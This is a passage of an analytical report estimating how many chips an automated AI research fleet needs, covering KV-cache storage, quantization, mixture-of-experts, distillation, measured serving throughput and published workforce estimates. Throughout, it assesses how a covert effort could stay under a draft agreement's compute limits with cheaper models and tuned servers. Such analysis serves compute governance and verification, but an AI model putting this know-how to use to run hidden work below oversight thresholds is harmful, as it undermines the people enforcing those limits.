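Solid-state drives can easily hold 2.7 TB, and a drive that reads 7 GB per second returns one agent's cache in one second. In *Building py-kvcache* (2026), loading a small Llama model's cache from such a drive became faster than recomputing it when the stored part made up 78% of an 8,000-token prompt or 8% of an 80,000-token one, which is about 6,200 tokens in both cases. An agent with 100,000 tokens is far beyond that threshold, although the threshold depends on the model and the hardware. DeepSeek already keeps the long-range caches of V4.1-Flash on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours.

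The cache of an agent waiting for a training run should therefore go to ordinary memory if there is room and to a drive if there isn't. Deleting it is a tolerable fallback, because recomputing the caches of 65 returning agents every hour would take up about 7% of the server's time. With DeepSeek-V3, all 390 idle caches would need six times the space available on the chips. With V4.1-Flash, they would take up only about 36 GB, and the operator could leave them there.

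## Smaller and cheaper models: distillation, quantization and mixture of experts

An operator can also run more agents on the same chips by using a smaller model or by reducing the compute or memory the current model needs. If these measures cut the number of chips needed tenfold, a program that seemed to need 1,000 chips would need 100.

### What each technique saves

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student has fewer parameters, so it needs less memory, and processing each token takes less arithmetic and fewer reads from memory.

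Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This reduces the memory the model takes up and the amount of data the chip has to read from it. It speeds up arithmetic only on chips that can calculate directly with the shorter numbers.

In most layers, a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a few of its experts, which are blocks of weights. This reduces the arithmetic, but the server still has to keep every expert in memory because the next token may need any of them.

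*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers two models trained on the same data. One is a dense model, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. The other is a mixture of experts, which has 36 billion parameters but uses about a seventh as many per token as the dense model. Each takes up 65 to 70 GiB, but to write one token for a single agent, the server reads 62 GiB of the dense model and only 10 GiB of the mixture. The mixture scored 58.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line, against 62.6% for the dense model, and the two tied on Humanity's Last Exam. The mixture also has a new attention design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

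### How many experts a batch touches

The saving in reading shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens need different experts. Suppose each token picks *k* of *N* experts at random. The chance that one token skips a given expert is 1 − k ÷ N, so the share of experts that a batch of B tokens touches is on average:

share touched = 1 − (1 − k ÷ N)^B

DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer.

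| Tokens in the batch | Experts touched | Share of all experts | Tokens served by each expert read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 57 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 163 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 252 | 98% | 4.1 |
| 256 | 256 | nearly 100% | 8.0 |

*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the values for 8 and 32 tokens closely match those observed in DeepSeek R1, which has the same number of experts. Some tasks concentrate routing on fewer experts. *MoE-Spec* (2026) found that, in a small model, eight experts accounted for more than 90% of the routing probability when the model wrote code, compared with 24 when it summarized news articles. Coding agents may therefore use fewer experts than the formula predicts.

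Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. If the server checks three drafted tokens along with the next token for each of eight agents, it processes 32 tokens per step. Those tokens would use 163 experts instead of 57 if experts were chosen at random. The true number is lower, because consecutive tokens from one agent tend to use some of the same experts.

Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, measured these layers and found that in moderate batches their running time depends mainly on the number of distinct experts read. A mixture therefore needs very large batches before doing less arithmetic makes decode faster. On the example server with eight H200s, a dense model would reach the arithmetic limit at about 206 agents, ignoring their contexts. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it needs about 18 times as many agents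 to reach that limit. With 128 agents, a dense model of the same total size would write tokens almost as fast as DeepSeek-V3.

In prefill, by contrast, the mixture saves nearly the full factor of 18 even for a small population.

Operators can reduce the number of experts a batch uses by slightly changing which experts the model chooses. Oncescu and colleagues let tokens use experts that the server had already read from memory for other tokens. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in expert layers by 39% for one model and 15% for a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. This helps a small operator, but it recovers only part of the efficiency lost by running small batches.

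### What 4-bit storage costs

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and takes up 706 GiB in 16-bit form, 364 GiB in 8-bit and 214 GiB in 4-bit. Going from 8 bits to 4 saves less than half the memory because the developers left parts of the model in 16 bits and the 4-bit format needs extra scaling factors. The weights alone need at least ten H100s in 16-bit form and three in 4-bit form. For a very small research effort, needing fewer chips may be the main benefit of quantization.

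Short tests show little damage from 4-bit quantization. *K2-Horizon* reports that the 4-bit version lost about half a point on an average of seven benchmarks, but it includes no agent benchmark for that version. Smaller models lose more. With a different 4-bit format, the family's 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing on average, while the 3.7-billion-parameter model fell from 73.2% to 66.3%.

Quantization may also lengthen a model's reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several quantization methods on a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the better methods barely changed its accuracy but lengthened its reasoning by 4% to 14%. Simply rounding each number to the nearest 4-bit value lengthened it by 43%. At 3 bits the increase was 19% to 60%, and for a model with 4 billion parameters it reached 292%. Much of the extra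 text repeated earlier steps.

Longer reasoning reduces throughput by more than the extra tokens alone would, because each agent also uses more memory and holds it for longer. When Lian and colleagues made reasoning 10% longer in a test on one H100, the chip completed about 15% fewer requests per second.

Quantization can cause an agent to make more errors without noticeably lowering its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and task on a customer-service benchmark and found no significant drop in score at 4 bits. But in one combination, the share of tool calls that named a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score stayed about the same because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. If only conversations with at most two failed calls counted as successes, the 4-bit agent would have scored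 17 points lower than the original.

The 4-bit model mostly repeated errors that the original made, and models that rarely made them at 16 bits were largely unaffected. An operator could therefore look for a model that makes few such errors before quantizing it. The 8-bit versions were almost undamaged.

A failed tool call in research usually uses a few hundred tokens, because the agent sees an error message and tries again, but a badly chosen experiment can occupy other chips for days before anyone notices. The benchmark measures failed tool calls, so its flat scores are weak evidence about how well agents choose experiments.

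Evidence on harder agent work is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits, although the largest model's score fell from 13.9% to about 11%. The study left out the hardest problems because no version solved any. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes tests by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit storage reduced performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

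Small studies of this kind can easily mislead. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered when a tool failed. For one model, changing only the prompt moved the gap from 50 points in favor of one precision to 35 points in favor of the other.

Training that simulates the rounding can recover some of the lost accuracy, because the model adapts to it. In Lian and colleagues' test of the 4-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, this raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 73% for the original model and 65% for the best method without such training. A covert effort that only copied a finished model would need extra hardware and expertise to do this.

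On this evidence, 8-bit storage is safe for most purposes, and 4-bit storage is a reasonable choice for a large model if operators test it on their own tasks. Going below 4 bits is a poor trade. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that giving a 2-bit model a larger token budget made it write much more without making it more accurate.

### How much ability small models lose

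In a test of distillation published in January 2025, DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1. The smaller model then solved 57% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 66% for R1. The same starting model solved 40% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's examples. Distillation transferred much of R1's skill, though these were short problems with checkable answers.

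Comparisons on research tasks are harder to find, and developers rarely say how much of a small model's ability came from a larger one. The next best evidence is the scores of current models of different sizes. The table uses results from *K2-Horizon* for two open-weight models and for the best of three closed ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5).

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | GLM-5.2, 753 billion parameters | Best of three closed models |
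|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 79.8% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.7% | 50.5% | 53.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 33.9% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 5.4% | 20.9% | 22.9% |

Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, matches GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size, at command-line tasks but solves only a quarter as many of the physics problems. An operator who judged the models by the first two rows of the table would conclude that Qwen3.8 was good enough, and could be badly wrong about research that requires new ideas. Qwen3.8 also saves less computation than its size suggests. It uses 27 billion parameters per token and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, so it needs only about a third less arithmetic.

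By these scores, the best open-weight model is close to the three closed ones, but none of those three is its maker's strongest. Agents also differ in how many turns they take. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the largest K2-Horizon model passed 70.2% of trials in an average of 24.9 turns. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 80.4% and 78.2%, with an average of 11.4 turns.

The gap also closes with time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. The benchmarks were general tests of knowledge, reasoning and chat, so the lag in research ability could be longer.

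### The falling price of a given score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its figures come from Epoch AI's study of the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

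The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, implies a 64-fold fall a year. It uses two coding benchmarks. One consists of unusual machine learning tasks, so it is closer to AI research than Epoch's five benchmarks are.

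A 13-fold fall in price reduces the hardware requirement only to the extent that it comes from better models and software. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profit margins or buy newer chips. Lower profit margins do not help a covert effort, and a newer chip already counts as several H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure does not separate the effect of better models and software from these other causes.

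The estimate also doesn't show that research is getting cheaper at that rate, since none of the five benchmarks contains research tasks. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. If no model can yet do a task to the required standard, the task has no price that could fall.

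### Could a fleet shrink tenfold?

The savings from quantization, mixture of experts and distillation can't simply be multiplied together, because they apply to different resources. Four-bit storage cuts the memory a model needs to about a third of what it needs at 16 bits, a mixture of experts cuts DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic by a factor of 18, and a distilled student might have a tenth or a hundredth of its teacher's parameters. A server speeds up only if the operator reduces the load on the resource that limits it.

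Much of the saving may also be in the estimate already, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and the example server stores it in 8 bits. It may well need a tenth of the hardware that a dense 16-bit model of the same total size would need. Applying that saving again to an estimate based on DeepSeek-V3 would count it twice.

The table shows how further savings change the server time needed for one researcher-day of 2 million output tokens and 43 million new input tokens. It assumes the same eight H200s and 100,000 tokens of context per agent. As before, the reading time leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another. The 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 shrinks in the same proportion as the K2-Horizon model did. The small model is K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model, stored mostly in 8 bits.

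| Model | Agents that fit | Minutes to write the output | Minutes to read new input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 65 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 104 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 64 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| The same small model with DeepSeek-V3's cache design | 248 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A model with a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters fits no more agents in memory, because each token of context takes up 147 KB, compared with 70 KB in DeepSeek-V3. The larger caches use up the memory that the smaller weights free. If the small model stored its context as compactly as DeepSeek-V3, it would need about a quarter of the original server time. Quantizing it to 4 bits would then add only one agent per chip, because its weights already take up less than a tenth of the memory. The savings from distillation and quantization therefore overlap when contexts fill most of the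 memory.

The gains multiply when arithmetic is the limit, as in prefill or when caches are very small. Halving the active parameters and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would then make the server four times as fast. According to *ReSET* (2026), Nvidia's B200 calculates about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. To use that speed, the server also has to round the intermediate results to 4 bits, and in *K2-Horizon*'s tests that rounding caused most of the loss in accuracy. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the second row of the table shows no gain in reading.

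All of these figures assume that the cheaper model needs the same number of tokens, which is doubtful. If the small model takes twice as many turns, as the largest K2-Horizon model did compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the fourfold saving becomes twofold at best. Failed attempts reduce the saving further. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 44.6% of Terminal-Bench trials, and the largest model in its family passed 70.2%. If attempts were independent and successes could be reliably identified, the two models would need an average of 2.2 and 1.4 attempts per success, respectively. On the physics problems, Qwen3.8 would need about 19 attempts and GLM-5.2 about 5. In research, it isn't safe to assume either that attempts are independent or that successes can be reliably identified.

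The student also needs a strong teacher. DeepSeek's result suggests that a small model learns much less without one, and a student that only imitates gets no examples of work its teacher can't do. A covert effort might avoid this problem by copying an open-weight model that someone else has already distilled. Training a student from scratch would take a lot of computation. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 22 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 9 × 10^23 operations, which is just under the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and roughly a month's work for 1,000 H100s. Training an existing small model further, as DeepSeek did, takes far less.

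A tenfold reduction is therefore plausible if the starting model is wasteful, or if the work is routine and programs can check it. A factor of two to four looks more realistic if the starting model is already an efficient mixture of experts, and the smaller model may save nothing on the hardest research. The best closed models could be much larger than DeepSeek-V3, which would leave more room for savings, but their makers don't publish their sizes.

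### One planner and many workers

An operator doesn't have to choose one model for everything. A large model could plan the research and judge the results while small models write routine code, watch training runs and search through logs. Suppose the planner writes a share *p* of the tokens, a worker's token takes 1/r as much hardware as a planner's, and workers need *m* times as many tokens for the same work. Compared with a fleet that uses only the large model, the mixed fleet needs:

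relative hardware = p + (1 − p) × m ÷ r

If the planner writes 10% of the tokens and the workers need a quarter as much hardware per token, the mixed fleet needs 33% of the original hardware. It needs 55% if the workers use twice as many tokens, and saves nothing if they use four times as many. Even if the workers needed no hardware, the planner would still need 10% of the original amount.

Dividing work between small and large models makes most sense when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were far more reliable at monitoring training runs than at writing code for inference and serving. Small models could probably do much of the monitoring, and the operator could keep the large model for writing the code.

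Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal used the same worker agent to code and run all the experiments, and its results suggest that a good planner is valuable even when the worker doesn't change. The benchmark did not test how much smaller the worker could be before the results got worse.

Some practitioners doubt that splitting the work saves much. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads the Science of Scaling team at Anthropic, argues that a bigger model can be cheaper overall if it reaches an equally good answer in far fewer tokens. This corresponds to *m* exceeding *r* in the formula. Moskovitz works for a company that sells large models, but the difference in turns on Terminal-Bench also supports his argument.

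Mixed fleets also need computation that the formula leaves out. A worker can't use the planner's KV cache, because each model computes its own keys and values, so it must process everything the planner passes on as new input. The planner then has to process and check what the worker returns. Short instructions and summaries reduce the work for both models, but risk omitting something important.

The benefit of using small models also depends on the size of the fleet. If an operator with 128 agents moved all but eight to small models, the large model would still occupy all of its chips but run a batch of only eight. On the example server, each planner token would then take about four times as much hardware. An operator with one or two servers would probably do better with a single model, while one with hundreds of planners could fill the large model's batches and give the routine work to small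 models.

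## What real servers deliver compared with their specifications

Most of the speeds given so far for the eight-chip server come from data sheets and arithmetic. The master formula uses delivered throughput, the tokens per second a chip produces with real software and a real mix of reading and writing. Utilization is the share of the data sheet's peak speed that does useful work. Utilization differs from the formula's last term, the share of the day, because a chip can be fully loaded day and night and still use only 10% of its arithmetic speed. Measured throughput already includes this loss, so multiplying it by utilization would count the loss twice.

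### DeepSeek's account of its own service

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's public service in early 2025, which ran V3 and R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours on February 27 and 28. The service received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were already in its cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips.

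That average comes to 1,814 chips, so each chip generated about 93 million tokens a day, or 1,070 per second. The same chips also processed the input. DeepSeek reported that a server averaged about 14,800 output tokens per second during decode and 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, during prefill. At those speeds, generating the output required about 131 servers and processing the input about 95, which together match the reported average. An estimate based on decode speed alone would be 160 million output tokens per chip per day, 73% too high.

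DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used the service, so the figure is for chips that were busy most of the time. If the 278 servers in use at the peak had stayed assigned to the service all day, the average would have been 76 million tokens per chip.

Research agents would get much less from the same hardware, because DeepSeek's average context behind each output token was only 4,989 tokens. In the earlier example, where agents had 100,000 tokens of context, eight H200s took 22 minutes to generate a researcher-day of 2 million output tokens. That is about 16 million output tokens per chip per day, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's figure.

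### What current chips deliver

SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark tests DeepSeek R1 at 8-bit precision with requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Its totals include both input and output, so only about a ninth of each total is output. The GB200 and GB300 are chips from Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The table's H100 and GB300 results come from SemiAnalysis' comparison of those two chips, the GB200 result from its comparison of the GB200 with the H100, and the H200 result from its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*.

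| Source and chip | Tokens per second for each user | New tokens per second per chip, input and output | Output tokens per chip per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, H800 | 20 to 22 | 2,770 | 93 million |
| InferenceX, H100 | 45 | 739 | 7 million |
| InferenceX, H200 | 50 | 982 | 9 million |
| InferenceX, GB200 | 54 | 6,310 | 61 million |
| InferenceX, GB300 | 45 | 8,703 | 84 million |

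The H100 seems to generate only a thirteenth as many output tokens as DeepSeek's H800s, but much of the gap comes from the workload. The test has eight new input tokens for each output token, while DeepSeek's service had 1.6 because its cache supplied the rest of the input. The gap is less than fourfold when all new tokens, input and output, are counted. Speed per user explains much of the remaining gap. An H200 processes 249 tokens per second when each user gets 100 per second, and 1,388 when each gets 30. The highest rate SemiAnalysis measured on it in any configuration was 2,965, close to DeepSeek's result.

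These requests are much shorter than an agent's. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test that replays 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, including the pauses while tools run. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports a headline throughput of 82,770 tokens per second for one GB300 chip when each agent gets 103, but nearly all of those tokens are cached input. If output has the same share as in the median request, the chip writes about 260 tokens per second, or 22 million a day. The requests used to test this model were somewhat shorter, and their medians would give 33 million a day. Both daily figures are rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the true average. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters,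 49 billion of them active, so it's larger than R1.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test of how many agents a system can serve at once. The test replays coding sessions averaging about 27,000 input tokens per request and adds agents until the system misses its speed targets. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, at 30 tokens per second per agent. Artificial Analysis lists its slowest target as 20 tokens per second, so the exact test condition is unclear. The 41-fold gap probably overstates the difference between the chips, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200s itself and warns that they may have more room to improve.

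Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A covert effort that couldn't buy new chips would miss whatever part of that gain came from hardware.

### Why most of the arithmetic speed goes unused

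In its estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, Epoch AI assumed that inference uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, based partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's service fits that range. It processed 434 billion new tokens in the day, at 74 billion operations each, or about 205 trillion operations per second per chip. According to 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, the service ran at the same precision as DeepSeek's training, which was mostly 8-bit. At that precision, the chips used about 10% of their peak speed, not counting the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another.

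A well-engineered server can still have low utilization. The example server with 65 agents uses about 1% of its arithmetic speed in decode and, by assumption, 50% in prefill, which averages 16% over a whole researcher-day. If the agents read less new text, utilization would fall even though the server would finish sooner. Epoch notes that a count of total memory bandwidth could suit long contexts better than a count of operations. However, *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a server can run out of memory capacity while both its arithmetic units and its bandwidth are partly unused.

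Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference to 111 InferenceX runs of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their listed arithmetic speed but only 30% of their listed bandwidth, including time lost to communication. Erdil had assumed 75% of bandwidth and counted communication separately. With Epoch's two percentages, the eight H200s would need about 56 minutes for the researcher-day instead of 22. Epoch also estimates that good speculative decoding triples the decode speed of a given batch, which would bring the time back to about 22 minutes. The 22-minute figure is therefore reasonable for a well-tuned server but optimistic for one without speculative decoding.

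Epoch's model also gives a rough estimate of how steeply output falls as contexts grow. For a similar Kimi model on 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, it implies about 5,900 output tokens per second per chip with 8,000 tokens of input, 1,800 with 25,000 and 150 with 128,000. Epoch's model treats all input as new, so part of this fall comes from processing that an agent's cache would avoid. The trend is more informative than the absolute figures, because the first figure is six times the GB300's measured output on DeepSeek R1, although that measurement used a different model, precision and speed per user.

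### Where H100-equivalents mislead

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates H100-equivalents from listed 8-bit speed alone. The table also includes memory and bandwidth. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese accelerator, are approximate and use its 16-bit speed relative to the H100's.

| | H100 | H200 | GB300 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
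| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB | 128 GB |
| Bandwidth per chip | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Memory per H100-equivalent | 80 GB | 141 GB | 114 GB | 160 GB |
| Bandwidth per H100-equivalent | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but in the InferenceX tests the H200 processed roughly 1.5 times as many tokens as the H100 when each user received 50 tokens per second, and nearly three times as many when each received about 75.

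The difference in memory matters for a limit such as the 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues. That limit covers 16 H100s, 16 H200s, six GB300s or 20 Ascends. With one shared copy of DeepSeek-V3 and 100,000 tokens of context per agent, the H100s would have room for 86 agents, the H200s for 225, the GB300s for 150 and the Ascends for 268. The number of agents rises faster than memory because the weights take up the same amount of memory on any chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* shows the same effect in a real test. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but servers with B300s cached about twice as many tokens of agents' context, 43 million compared with 22 million.

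A full GB300 rack counts as about 182 H100-equivalents. On DeepSeek R1 it does the work of roughly 850 H100s at 45 tokens per second per user and more than 1,800 at 71. Its memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent is slightly lower than the H100's, so memory bandwidth cannot explain the gap. The rack's fast links probably explain much of it, because running R1 on H100s requires spreading it over more than one server.

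SemiAnalysis better isolated the effect of the rack by comparing the GB300 with the B300, a chip of the same generation in eight-chip servers. Each GB300 in the rack processed 1.9 times as many tokens as a B300 at 73 tokens per second per user, and 3.7 times as many at 126. In February, Patel and colleagues had found almost no advantage for an older rack at 130 tokens per second per user, so the result depends heavily on software and settings.

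The Ascend's specifications make it look better for agents than its count in H100-equivalents suggests, but Quilici and colleagues list no Chinese accelerators among the chips they test. Specifications alone are weak evidence. AMD's MI300X has more arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth than the H200, yet in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison*, the H200 processed 2.6 times as many tokens as the MI300X at 19 tokens per second per user and 3.8 times as many at 26. The most likely reason is that the software suits the MI300X less well.

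### Would a research fleet be more efficient than a public service?

A public service needs enough chips for its busiest hour. DeepSeek's peak was 23% above its average, so a fleet that always has work waiting could get up to 23% more output from the same chips than a service that left its spare servers idle.

Tolerance for delay matters more. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of R1 gave each user about 35 tokens per second. On H200s, the configuration with the highest throughput produces more than twice as much as one that gives each user 30 tokens per second. Research agents can also wait longer for a reply to begin. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output on agent traffic by 141% but increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. An agent working overnight could accept that wait, though few people would. Even for agents,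 such delays can become too long, since waiting 59 seconds before each of 1,000 sequential actions adds up to about 16 hours.

An operator with one main workload can also tune its servers for that workload, and much of the necessary software is public. About two months after DeepSeek published its figures, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described an open-source system running on 96 H100s. Each of its decode servers generated 22,300 tokens per second with 2,000-token inputs. DeepSeek's servers averaged 14,800, but they were serving the public, which is harder than a controlled test. vLLM's developers report that their open-source serving program sustains 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in large installations that resemble production.

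Reaching such speeds takes many chips, and a covert effort might have only a few servers. It might also have older chips, which receive less attention from software developers. Quilici and colleagues found that the H100 and H200 generation performed poorly on agent traffic with Kimi K3, partly because neither Nvidia nor vLLM's maintainers had focused on tuning that combination. Older chips do better with fewer agents. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with newer chips per dollar at low loads but fell behind at high loads, where it ran short of memory.

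Less skilled engineers would also have trouble noticing mistakes. In one case described by Quilici and colleagues, a serving program put cached text in the wrong places, and the model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a long document. After a correction, it found all 128. A speed test would not have revealed the fault, and a research program could have spent weeks on work by agents that couldn't use most of their notes. Agents may not be able to replace skilled engineers here, since OpenAI's agents usually needed help to write serving code.

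A covert fleet with hundreds of modern chips and good engineers could plausibly deliver more per chip than a public service. A fleet with a few dozen older chips might raise its output two- to threefold by keeping the chips fully loaded and accepting slower responses. But using separate eight-chip servers instead of a rack could by itself cancel that gain, and older chips or poorly tuned software could reduce output further.

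## Published estimates and the chip counts they imply

Most published estimates give the number of AI workers that a company's hardware could support. Dividing the hardware by that number gives the chips per researcher-equivalent. The results range from about 0.02 to almost 5 H100-equivalents, partly because "worker" means something different in each estimate.

### OpenAI's hardware as a workforce

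In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million digital workers. Based on reporting by the news outlet The Information, Epoch put OpenAI's total stock at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It assigned 44% of that, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, to inference.

Epoch used two methods to estimate how many tokens this hardware produces a day. The first starts with the hardware's capacity, about 10^25 operations a day at 5% to 30% utilization. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations and the hardware can generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method starts with ChatGPT's usage, probably about 4 billion messages sent a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for outside developers brings it to 20 trillion. Combining the methods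 gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch compares this with 35 trillion tokens a day at Google. The comparison is a weak check because the Google figure is based on reported tokens processed, which may include input, and agents can read hundreds of tokens for each one they write.

Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the number in a person's thoughts gives about 80 million workers, and dividing by the number GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined these estimates into a median of 7 million workers, or 0.07 H100-equivalents per worker. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 workers, at 1.2 H100-equivalents each, to around 300 million, at 0.0016 each. OpenAI's chip stock adds little to this uncertainty, since Epoch's range for it spans less than a factor of two.

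At the median, each of Epoch's workers uses 2.7 million tokens a day, and each H100-equivalent generates 40 million. That token use is close to the middle of the working range for a researcher-day, but the throughput is high for research agents. If each chip generated 16 million tokens a day, as in the example server with eight H200s, one worker would need 0.17 H100-equivalents.

Chan and colleagues used Epoch's method, with a rounder supply of 10^13 tokens a day, to estimate 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They give no number of chips. Dividing Epoch's 480,000 H100-equivalents by their estimate gives 0.024 per researcher, with a range of 0.0024 to 0.24.

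That range is narrower than Epoch's only because it allows for error in the tokens per researcher-day but treats the daily supply of tokens as known. Epoch's chip count was also nearly a year old when Chan and colleagues published. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year. If the inference hardware had also tripled and still generated 10^13 tokens a day, each researcher would need 0.07 H100-equivalents, as in Epoch's estimate.

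### Estimates from prices

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, starts from prices to avoid guessing a model's size. In METR's time-horizon tests, about $80 of model use at API prices did work that takes a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of labor. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert labor takes about half an H100-hour. A researcher working eight hours a day then needs four H100-hours a day, or 0.17 of a chip running continuously.

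The essay compares this with the world's supply. Four million H100-equivalents would provide 8 million hours of labor every hour, which caseymilkweed puts at roughly 1% of the labor of about a billion knowledge workers. The true share would be larger because chips can run all day. Over 24 hours they would provide 192 million hours of labor, enough to replace 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 2.4% of knowledge workers.

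The conversion from dollars to chips is sensitive to the rental price, which it implicitly puts at about $12 an hour. If an operator could rent the same chip for $3 an hour, the $6 would buy two hours instead of half an hour, and the estimate would be four times as high for the same work. An API price also includes the seller's profit and other costs, which pushes the estimate up. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel, though they could.

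An eight-hour run on RE-Bench cost about $123, or $15 an hour, according to figures that caseymilkweed quotes from the benchmark's paper. That would be 1.3 H100-hours per hour of run time. The agents read 29 million tokens per run and wrote 499,000. Chan and colleagues use the count of written tokens, rounded to 500,000.

Without a cache, the example server would need 4.5 minutes to read the 29 million tokens and less than 4 minutes to write the 499,000. The RE-Bench paper acknowledges that proper caching could have made the runs much cheaper.

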